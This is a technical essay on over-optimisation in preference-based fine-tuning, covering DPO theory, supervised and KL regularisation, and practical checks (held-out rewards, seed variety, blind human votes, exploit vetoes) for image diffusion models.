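Theoretical work on language models shows that a model can fit the preference pairs perfectly and still produce bad outputs more often. Liu, Lu and colleagues use an example with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model produces them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, and the only data point is a vote for a over b. The DPO loss is lowest when b has zero probability, however the remaining probability is split between a and c. A model that produces a and c 50% of the time each therefore minimises the loss, although c is the worst response and is now five times as common.

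Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) give a more general argument in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Each comparison constrains only the difference between two log-ratios. Real datasets contain far fewer comparisons than there are possible responses, so many models can reach the same minimum. In their simplest case, there are three possible responses, and two voters disagree about which of the first two is better. The loss constrains only the balance between those two, so a model that always produces the third response also minimises it. The condition for their proof is harder to meet when votes do not conflict, but the example by Liu, Lu and colleagues shows that a single uncontested vote can leave the model the same freedom.

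Rafailov and colleagues also measured over-optimisation in practice. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven regularisation strengths. As the models moved further from the reference, their win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. With weak regularisation, quality often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Over-optimisation was worst in the smallest model and mildest with IPO, a loss that sets a fixed target for the margin. No separate reward model was involved, so the pairwise loss itself had become an unreliable objective.

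They also found that, within a given model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy on held-out pairs predicted output quality, and that weaker models relied more on simple features such as length. For images, the equivalent might be colour or contrast, which would fit the saturated pictures that Fu and colleagues saw after long Diffusion-DPO runs.

### Adding a supervised loss

The remedy that Liu, Lu and colleagues propose is close to the winner anchor in ERNIE-Image. It adds a loss that makes the model imitate the preferred responses:

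$$L_{\text{RPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(x^w\mid c)\right]$$

In the three-response example, the added term is lowest when a has all the probability, which leaves none for c. The derivation starts from a cautious reward model, which fits the votes but otherwise gives the trained model's responses as low a reward as possible. Under certain conditions, optimising against this reward is the same as adding the imitation loss. The resulting guarantee requires the data to cover only the good model that training is trying to match, not every model it might reach.

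The experiments give stronger evidence for the mechanism than for a gain in quality. On two language models of about 7 billion parameters, the imitation loss clearly slowed the fall in the probability of preferred responses. GPT-4 favoured the new method over DPO in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. Each figure comes from 150 examples, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so either lead could be chance. Scores on two chat benchmarks also showed slight to moderate gains.

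*Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024) compared forward and reverse KL regularisation alongside a pairwise preference loss, using diffusion models that controlled simulated robots on three manipulation tasks and three locomotion tasks. Forward KL, the direction that a supervised loss minimises, gave better results. This supports the general approach, but robot actions have far fewer dimensions than images, so the result may not hold for image generation.

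### What the KL term guarantees

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, ask how well the data must cover the possible responses for each method to work. For DPO they require global coverage, which means that for every model $\pi$ that training could produce,

$$\frac{\pi(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} \le C_{\text{global}}$$

for all prompts and responses. Here the reference model also generates the ranked data. For reward training with a KL penalty, the ratio has to stay bounded only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

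Their counterexample for DPO again has three responses. The reference produces only the first two, and DPO learns the rewards of both with a small error of 0.1 in the same direction. With $\beta = 1$, their probabilities then add up to $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, and the remaining 9.5% can go to the third response. With $\beta = 0.1$, 63% can go to the third response. Because the reference never produces that response, giving it any probability makes the KL divergence infinite and the model's score on the KL-penalised objective minus infinity.

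The KL term makes that score infinitely bad, however good the third response is. The result proves that DPO can produce responses outside the reference model's range, but it doesn't show that people will dislike those responses. The online method's advantage also depends on its explicit KL penalty, which is computed on the model's own samples during training. Reward fine-tuning with a preference term but no KL penalty also generates new samples throughout training, but it doesn't have the same guarantee.

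The guarantee is also loose. Song and colleagues show that if the learned reward always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, the KL divergence stays below $2R'/\beta$. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20. A model that always made the same image would stay within that limit, with a divergence of 13.8, if the reference produces that image once in a million samples.

HyPO combines DPO on stored pairs with a KL penalty on new, unlabelled samples. On summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. A 1.4-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern over three random seeds. HyPO still had a lower win rate than ordinary reward training. These results are the best evidence that preference pairs and a KL penalty can complement each other, although HyPO does not maximise a separate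 reward.

### How shared weights can help

The three-response examples exaggerate the problem because they treat every response as independent. Song and colleagues also simulated 100 responses that shared 16 features, with votes only on the first 50. The best response was among the other 50. DPO and online reward training both made it more likely, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. The model had learned from the votes which features were good, and this generalised to a response that was not in the preference data.

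In a second simulation, 500 responses shared no features, and DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses without any information about which were good. The simulations support the role of shared features better than the paper's small worked example, which, as printed, gives the unseen response the lowest reward of the three. A model trained on those rewards should produce that response less often.

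Image models resemble the first simulation more than the second. Votes against extra fingers on portraits may well reduce extra fingers on statues. But they would not reduce an artefact made of features absent from the ranked images, and a reward can push the model towards such an artefact without changing anything the votes cover.

### What carries over to diffusion models

Several assumptions in these papers fail for image diffusion, or hold only loosely:

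| Assumption | Paper | In image diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| There are finitely many possible responses | Song and colleagues | Images are practically continuous, and a model that concentrates on a few can make the coverage ratio enormous |
| The reference model made the ranked data | Song and colleagues | Most public pairs come from other generators |
| Training can compute the probability of a response | All three | Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors as a substitute |
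| The trained model produces only what the reference can | Liu, Lu and colleagues | Sampling noise makes this nearly always true and therefore almost meaningless |
| One reward explains all the votes | All three | Voters have different tastes |

The theorem behind the imitation loss also has a very large constant, which includes the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the range of the true reward. With $R = 5$, meaning people choose the best image over the worst 99.3% of the time, the factor is about 22,000. For the 851,293 pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2, the bound on lost reward is then above 14, although no model can lose more than 5. The theorem explains why a supervised loss should help, but its bound is too loose to show how much it would help with a real image dataset.

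Liu, Lu and colleagues also assume a pessimistic reward, whereas reward fine-tuning maximises a fixed reward model that may be far too optimistic about strange images. Their proof therefore doesn't cover the usual joint training loss, which adds a reward loss to a winner-only loss. The basic weakness of pairwise losses still applies, because image pairs are also few compared with the possible images.

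### Collecting pairs from the current model

The most direct remedy is to have people rank the model's own images during reward training. This keeps the data up to date and shows annotators the faults that are developing. *PRDP* provides indirect support from experiments that fine-tuned a diffusion model with the reward models HPSv2 and PickScore. After about 10 epochs, training on newly generated images matched the final result of training on a fixed set, and it then continued to improve. The same reward was used for training and evaluation, so the experiment shows that new samples help optimisation, not that they prevent over-optimisation.

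Collecting preference pairs mainly takes human time. If a vote takes ten seconds, 10,000 pairs with three votes each take about 83 hours, and every later round takes as long again. To save votes, a developer could send people only the images on which several reward models disagree. He et al. use this kind of disagreement to estimate uncertainty because training a whole ensemble of value networks would take too much compute. But this selection would miss images that every reward model wrongly scores highly, so some of the sample should be random.

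New pairs also go out of date, because they cover only the kinds of images the model was producing when they were collected. If the reward then pushes the model towards a new fault, the pairs won't cover it. Short rounds of reward training limit the model's drift between collections but require more collections.

### Using exploit images as losers

A developer can look for faults in advance by training on the reward alone until the images become visibly bad. Each bad image can then be paired as the loser against an image from an earlier checkpoint. People should vote on each pair to confirm the order, since a high-scoring image may be a real improvement. The search takes one extra training run per reward, or about 8 GPU-hours on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at the rate Xie and colleagues report, plus the voting.

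The two images should be as alike as possible apart from the fault. If they differ only in grain, their noised copies overlap at high noise, where the labels cancel, and separate at low noise, where the grain forms. The loss should then act mainly on the grain rather than the layout. Starting both checkpoints from the same noise is a simple way to get similar images. Ren and colleagues go further in their training method by branching both candidates from the same half-finished image. They warn that such pairs can become too similar to provide much training signal, and use the reward's gradient to widen the difference.

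The winner-only loss cannot use these losers, and a pairwise loss needs an anchor to stop it from simply raising their error. Even then, the pairs show only the faults that appeared in one run. Another random seed, or the same reward with those faults blocked, may lead to different ones.

An alternative is to train a detector on the bad images and add its score to the reward. The GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues lists an auxiliary artefact-detection reward as one remedy. A detector can score every new image directly, which a set of stored rejected images cannot do, but it is another network whose errors the diffusion model can learn to exploit.

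### Keeping a KL penalty where pairs are missing

A KL penalty needs no votes, so it can cover prompts that the preference data miss. One option is to apply it only to those prompts:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,c)\right] + \lambda L_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[u(c)\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\right)\right]$$

Here $u(c)$ is 1 if no ranked prompt is close to $c$, and 0 otherwise. This combination is an untested proposal. GARDO's results suggest that a selective penalty can work, though He and colleagues use scorer disagreement rather than the prompt to choose which images to penalise.

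Running the reference model to compute the penalty adds about 25% to the compute of a policy-gradient method, which spends about 1 unit on sampling each step and 3 on training it, and would spend 1 more on the reference model. If a fifth of the prompts need the penalty, the increase is about 5%. The penalty's weight still has to be tuned for each model, as Jena and colleagues found.

Evidence on the benefit of KL regularisation is mixed. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, an adaptive KL penalty reduced the white backgrounds while rewards stayed high. *iADD* (2026) compared methods at equal reward and at equal diversity. KL regularisation made its training more robust against reward hacking, but the penalised version did not match the paper's own method without KL.

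Prompt coverage is also only a rough guide to where the penalty is needed. A prompt for a portrait may have thousands of close matches in the data, yet the reward could push the portraits towards a texture that none of the ranked images contain. With $u(c) = 0$, that prompt would have no KL penalty to limit the drift. A small penalty on every prompt, with a larger one on uncovered prompts, would be safer.

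The penalty also cannot give the model an ability that the reference model lacks, such as drawing exactly ten objects. For such prompts, a developer needs good example images or a reward they can check directly, such as an object count.

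## Checking whether a run has been over-optimised

A low preference loss does not show that a run is sound, because reward training can create faults that appear in none of the ranked images. A developer needs evidence that is not used in either the reward loss or the preference loss, and has to set most of it aside before training starts.

1. Choose test prompts that neither loss uses. Label each one as covered or uncovered, depending on whether the ranked data contain a similar prompt, and generate images for all of them with the original model.
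2. Hold back some human pairs and at least two scoring models.
3. Plan a second run with the same settings but no preference term. Without it, nobody can tell what the term changed.
4. Save checkpoints throughout both runs. For each one, record the held-out scores, the error on held-back winners and the variety across seeds.
5. Look at 200 random images from the most promising checkpoint. A fault that affects 1% of images has an 87% chance of turning up at least once.
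6. Have people compare that checkpoint with the original model, without knowing which is which.

### Plotting a held-out reward

The easiest check is to score the images with a reward model that wasn't used in training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, call this cross-reward generalisation. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an aesthetic predictor and evaluated it with ImageReward. They also trained on HPSv2 and evaluated with PickScore, and vice versa. When they plotted the held-out score against the training reward, over-optimisation appeared as a curve that rises slowly or turns down.

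Plotting results against reward instead of training steps matters because a method that learns slowly seems less prone to over-optimisation when methods are compared at the same step. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found, for example, that updating a policy-gradient baseline 100 times per epoch instead of twice made it learn faster but over-optimise more. They also repeated one test on animals that were not in the training prompts.

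Plotting one curve for a run with the preference term and another for a run without it shows whether the term helps. If it does, the first curve is higher at the same trained reward. If the curves coincide and the regularised run only ends earlier, stopping the unregularised run sooner would have worked as well.

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that in long runs, the trained reward and a held-out PickScore rose together at first. Later, PickScore stalled or fell while the trained reward fluctuated or levelled off, so a plateau in the trained reward doesn't rule out over-optimisation. By then, the model had started adding people the prompt didn't mention and drifting towards anime when the prompt didn't ask for realism.

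Held-out scores can agree with human judgement. In the text-rendering comparison by Ye and colleagues, CLIP, PickScore and ImageReward all ranked the three fine-tuned models in the same order as the voters. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only three models and one kind of damage.

### Why shared votes make a weak check

A held-out reward trained on the same human pairs as the reward being optimised is likely to share its mistakes. Suppose both scores equal true quality plus a bonus for saturated colour. If fine-tuning lowers quality by 0.2 and raises the bonus by 0.5, both scores rise by 0.3 even though the images have got worse.

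Reward models trained on different human votes may still share biases. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of image inpainting, used several reward models to label training pairs. The model trained on HPSv2's labels scored better than most competitors on other public reward models, and the paper suggests that these reward models share biases. One possible reason is that some of them start from the same network, as PickScore and HPSv2 do with CLIP. ImageReward builds on BLIP instead, and HPSv3 on the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, according to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026).

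If the winners in the preference term come from Pick-a-Pic, PickScore is also not an independent check, whatever the trained reward is, because it was trained on the same dataset. For a run that combines an HPSv2 reward with Pick-a-Pic winners, ImageReward is the most independent of these four, though its prompts come from DiffusionDB, as do many of HPSv2's.

The second held-out score should measure a different kind of quality. Hong and colleagues separate rewards for looks and general preference, such as HPS and PickScore, from rewards for matching the prompt, such as object detectors and question-answering models. Prompt-matching scores can catch faults that preference scores miss. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an image optimised for HPSv3 that has a high score but violates details of its prompt. Some faults need a separate check. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) warns that fine-tuning on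 PickScore may make sexual or otherwise unsafe images more common even for harmless prompts, and another preference score may not flag them.

### Warning signs during training

Ye and colleagues suggest three signs that need no votes:

- The denoising loss of the fine-tuned model has risen by more than 10%. They say that the outputs are then "mostly hacked".
- The reward rises steeply.
- The standard deviation of the reward falls sharply.

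They offer these as indications and say they have not yet found a reliable automatic test. Only the first indication has a threshold, and they do not report how many checkpoints that threshold is based on.

The 10% rule needs care in a run with a winner-only term, because that term trains the quantity the rule monitors. The loss on the training winners can stay low while the model gets worse elsewhere. A better test measures the loss on held-back winners, using the same images, noise and step numbers at every checkpoint so that chance differences cancel. An average over noise levels can also hide damage. In a model that predicts noise, the error is smallest when the input is nearly all noise, and the layout forms at those noise levels. If they contribute 5% of the total, their error can double while the average rises by only 5%.

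A steep rise in reward does not by itself show that a run has been over-optimised, since good training also raises the reward quickly at first. The spread is no clearer a sign in the team's own results. The table gives the standard deviations for the smaller video model when it generates from text.

| Model | Spread of VideoAlign reward | Spread of VBench reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.520 | 0.027 |
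| DanceGRPO | 0.683 | 0.022 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.556 | 0.028 |
| DDRL | 0.594 | 0.024 |

DanceGRPO, which the team considers prone to reward hacking, had a wider spread than the original model on one reward and a narrower spread on the other. DDRL's spreads changed in the same directions, but by less. These figures describe finished models on test prompts. The spread among images for a single prompt during training may be more informative, because it shrinks when the images become alike.

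### Variety across seeds

A direct measure of variety is the average distance between every pair among eight images generated per prompt from fixed seeds, using features from an image network such as DINOv2. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) measured this for a public checkpoint of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that had been trained on GenEval with Flow-GRPO. The average distance fell from 0.36 to 0.24.

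Part of that fall in variety comes from the model improving, as they point out. Wrong images differ in many ways, so a model that makes fewer mistakes also produces less varied images. Measuring distance only among images that match the prompt would separate this effect from the rest of the fall. Measuring variety also doesn't detect faults that every image can share, so a model that adds grain to eight different compositions still scores well.

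### Accuracy on unseen human pairs

The held-back pairs allow another test. For each pair, compute how much the error has changed since before fine-tuning, on the winner and on the loser. The model ranks the pair correctly if

$$e^w_\theta - e^w_{\text{ref}} < e^l_\theta - e^l_{\text{ref}}$$

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on the preference pairs. The realistic maximum is well below 100% because some labels contradict the majority preference. If 23% of them do, a model that always predicts the majority preference scores 77%. A drop in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next suggests that optimising the reward is undoing what the model learned from the pairs.

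High accuracy is less reassuring because the test, like the Diffusion-DPO loss, misses damage that affects winners and losers equally. It also uses stored images rather than the ones the model now makes.

A developer can check for over-optimisation with a small set of new human votes. People compare pairs of images from the current checkpoint, and the developer counts how often the trained reward model gives the preferred image the higher score. If agreement has fallen from 70% at the start of the run to 52%, further increases in reward have little to do with what people like.

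### Blind comparison with the original model

The other tests approximate human votes. Each voter sees two images for the same prompt in random order, one from each model, and chooses one or declares a tie. The voters should be people outside the project. The comparison should include a run without the preference term, because comparing only the finished system with other methods, as HyperAlign's user study did, cannot show the term's effect. An earlier checkpoint is also worth including, since a model that beats the original 56% of the time may have beaten it 62% of the time a thousand steps earlier.

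Results should be reported separately for prompts that the preference pairs cover and prompts they don't. If the model wins 60% of votes on covered prompts and 45% on uncovered ones, an equal mix gives 52.5%, which looks as if the run changed little. This split tests only for prompts missing from the pairs, not for missing faults or styles.

The number of votes depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. To distinguish a true win rate of 55% from 50%, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the requirement is

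$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.55\times 0.45}}{0.55-0.50}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

The figure of 780 assumes independent votes and excludes ties. If a fifth of votes are ties, the total is about 980. Detecting a 60% win rate takes only about 190 votes, while detecting a 52% win rate takes about 4,900. Covered and uncovered prompts require 780 votes each, and showing that the two groups' win rates differ by five points takes about 1,600 votes in each.

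Repeated votes on one prompt count for less, because they partly measure the same two images again. With $m$ votes per prompt and a correlation $\rho$ between them, $n$ votes are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, a thousand votes spread over 100 prompts give about as much information as 270 independent votes, so money is better spent on more prompts than on more voters per prompt. Resampling whole prompts when computing the margin of error, as Ban and colleagues do, automatically accounts for the correlation between votes on the same prompt.

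AI judges are cheaper but can disagree about the result. Ban and colleagues trained two FLUX.2-dev runs, each on a single preference reward. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the Arena run a win rate of 50.7% against the original model and the PickScore run 46.1%, while GPT-5.4 gave them 41.7% and 51.7%. The team's best model won 66.0% of comparisons according to Gemini and 57.2% according to GPT-5.4. On Arena's public leaderboard, it scored 69 points above the original in blind votes by people, which corresponds to winning about 60% of decided votes.

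Choosing the best checkpoint and reporting its result on the same prompts inflates the result. Testing it on a second set of prompts avoids this. The best model scored lower, at 60.1%, on 791 prompts that were not used to choose it, although the team attributes the drop mainly to those prompts being simpler.

### What an average hides

Zhang and Liu show how much a single benchmark score can hide. They generated 32 images for each of 553 GenEval prompts from three models: the original, the Flow-GRPO checkpoint trained with a KL penalty, and a version trained without the penalty. They scored every image with an object detector. The average success rate was 51% for the original, 91% for the model trained with the penalty and 92% for the one trained without it.

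The KL penalty made no difference to that average. But without it, every image had the same pale background, and different seeds gave nearly identical compositions. Success rates fell more than 10 percentage points below the original model's on ten prompts without the penalty and on one prompt with it. For "a white sandwich", the success rate was 28% for the original model, 84% with the penalty and 3% without. The unpenalised model did better on "a purple bear", which it drew as an animal every time, while the other two drew a toy that the detector classed as a teddy bear.

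On the benchmark average, the original model needs 31 attempts to match one image from the KL-trained model. But it needs between 4 and 10 attempts for five of the six skills, while for the sixth, spatial relations such as "a dog right of a tie", 128 attempts are not enough.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the best of several images from the original model shows whether fine-tuning was worth its side effects. Outside spatial relations, letting the detector pick the best of 8 images from the original model recovered 90% of the gain. If a developer finds the same with a preference-regularised model, training has mainly saved sampling time, which hardly justifies any loss of realism. On spatial relations, selection recovered only 41% of the gain, so the model did learn something new there.

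New abilities may not extend far beyond the training prompts. In a smaller run on relations only, success rose from 17% to 53% for objects that appeared in training, but to 40% when both objects were new. Test prompts should therefore include objects that were not in the training prompts. All these results were scored by the same detector that supplied the training reward, and none of the models was trained with a preference term.

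### Penalising the exploits that an audit finds

Inspecting failed images can reveal faults that the scores don't measure. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of a model that beat the original in 64.2% of Gemini's comparisons. Its training reward combined human preference with checklists for the content of each prompt. Two exploits recurred: garbled text that nobody had requested, and photographic realism in place of a requested style such as a storybook illustration.

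Each fault has its own detector question. The judge can detect garbled text from a single image, but to detect drift towards realism it compares the new image with one from the original model, with the pair presented in both orders. A detector triggers only when the fault conflicts with the prompt, so a request for a photograph does not trigger the realism check.

The detectors work as a veto. Let $z$ be an image's normalised preference reward, and let $v$ be 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. The reward becomes

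$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

With the veto, an image with garbled text and a preference reward of 1.2 gets 0, while one with a reward of −0.5 stays at −0.5. A clean image gets no bonus, so the model cannot gain reward just by satisfying the detectors. Adding the detector results to the reward as a bonus worked much worse. Under the Arena reward, the win rate was 52.6% with the bonus and 63.5% with the veto. Under PickScore, it was 41.9% with the bonus and 57.1% with the veto.

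The veto did not raise the overall win rate, which was 64.2% without it. But the models with and without the veto failed on mostly different prompts: one clearly lost to the original model on 204 prompts and the other on 234, with only 92 in common. Clean text accounted for 9% of wins with the veto and 3% without. Averaging the two models' weights gave the highest win rate, 66.0%.

A veto should be easy to combine with a preference term, because it changes only the reward loss. It is also useful for faults that don't appear in the ranked images, which raising $\lambda$ may do little to fix. Each run should still be audited separately.

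### From symptom to change

Poor winners and a high $\lambda$ can look alike, because both make the model's images resemble the preference data. A short run on the preference term alone helps distinguish them. If people like its images less than the original model's, the winners are probably the problem. Otherwise, $\lambda$ is the first thing to lower. No study has tested these diagnoses, so the table gives a starting point for the next run.

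| Symptom | Likely cause | Change to make |
|---|---|---|
| The trained reward rises, held-out scores fall, and the error on held-back winners rises | $\lambda$ is too low | Triple $\lambda$, or use a checkpoint from before the held-out curve turns down |
| The reward barely rises and the error on winners stays low | $\lambda$ is too high | Divide $\lambda$ by three |
| The error on winners falls, but people prefer the original model even on covered prompts | Poor winners | Use top-ranked images from stronger generators, after comparing them with the model's own |
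| The model wins on covered prompts and loses on uncovered ones | Missing prompts | Collect ranked images for those prompts, or add a KL penalty there |
| One fault recurs on covered prompts while the error on winners is steady | The ranked images do not show the fault | Add exploit images as losers with an anchor on the winners, or veto the fault in the reward |
| Accuracy on unseen pairs rises, but so do the errors on both winners and losers | The pairwise loss is spoiling the losers | Add or strengthen the anchor on the winners |
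| Different seeds give nearly the same image | The reward favours one style or layout | Use an earlier checkpoint, add a KL penalty, or weight the preference term more at high noise |
| Held-out scores rise, but people see no improvement | The held-out scores share the trained reward's biases | Replace them with scores that use other votes and another base network |
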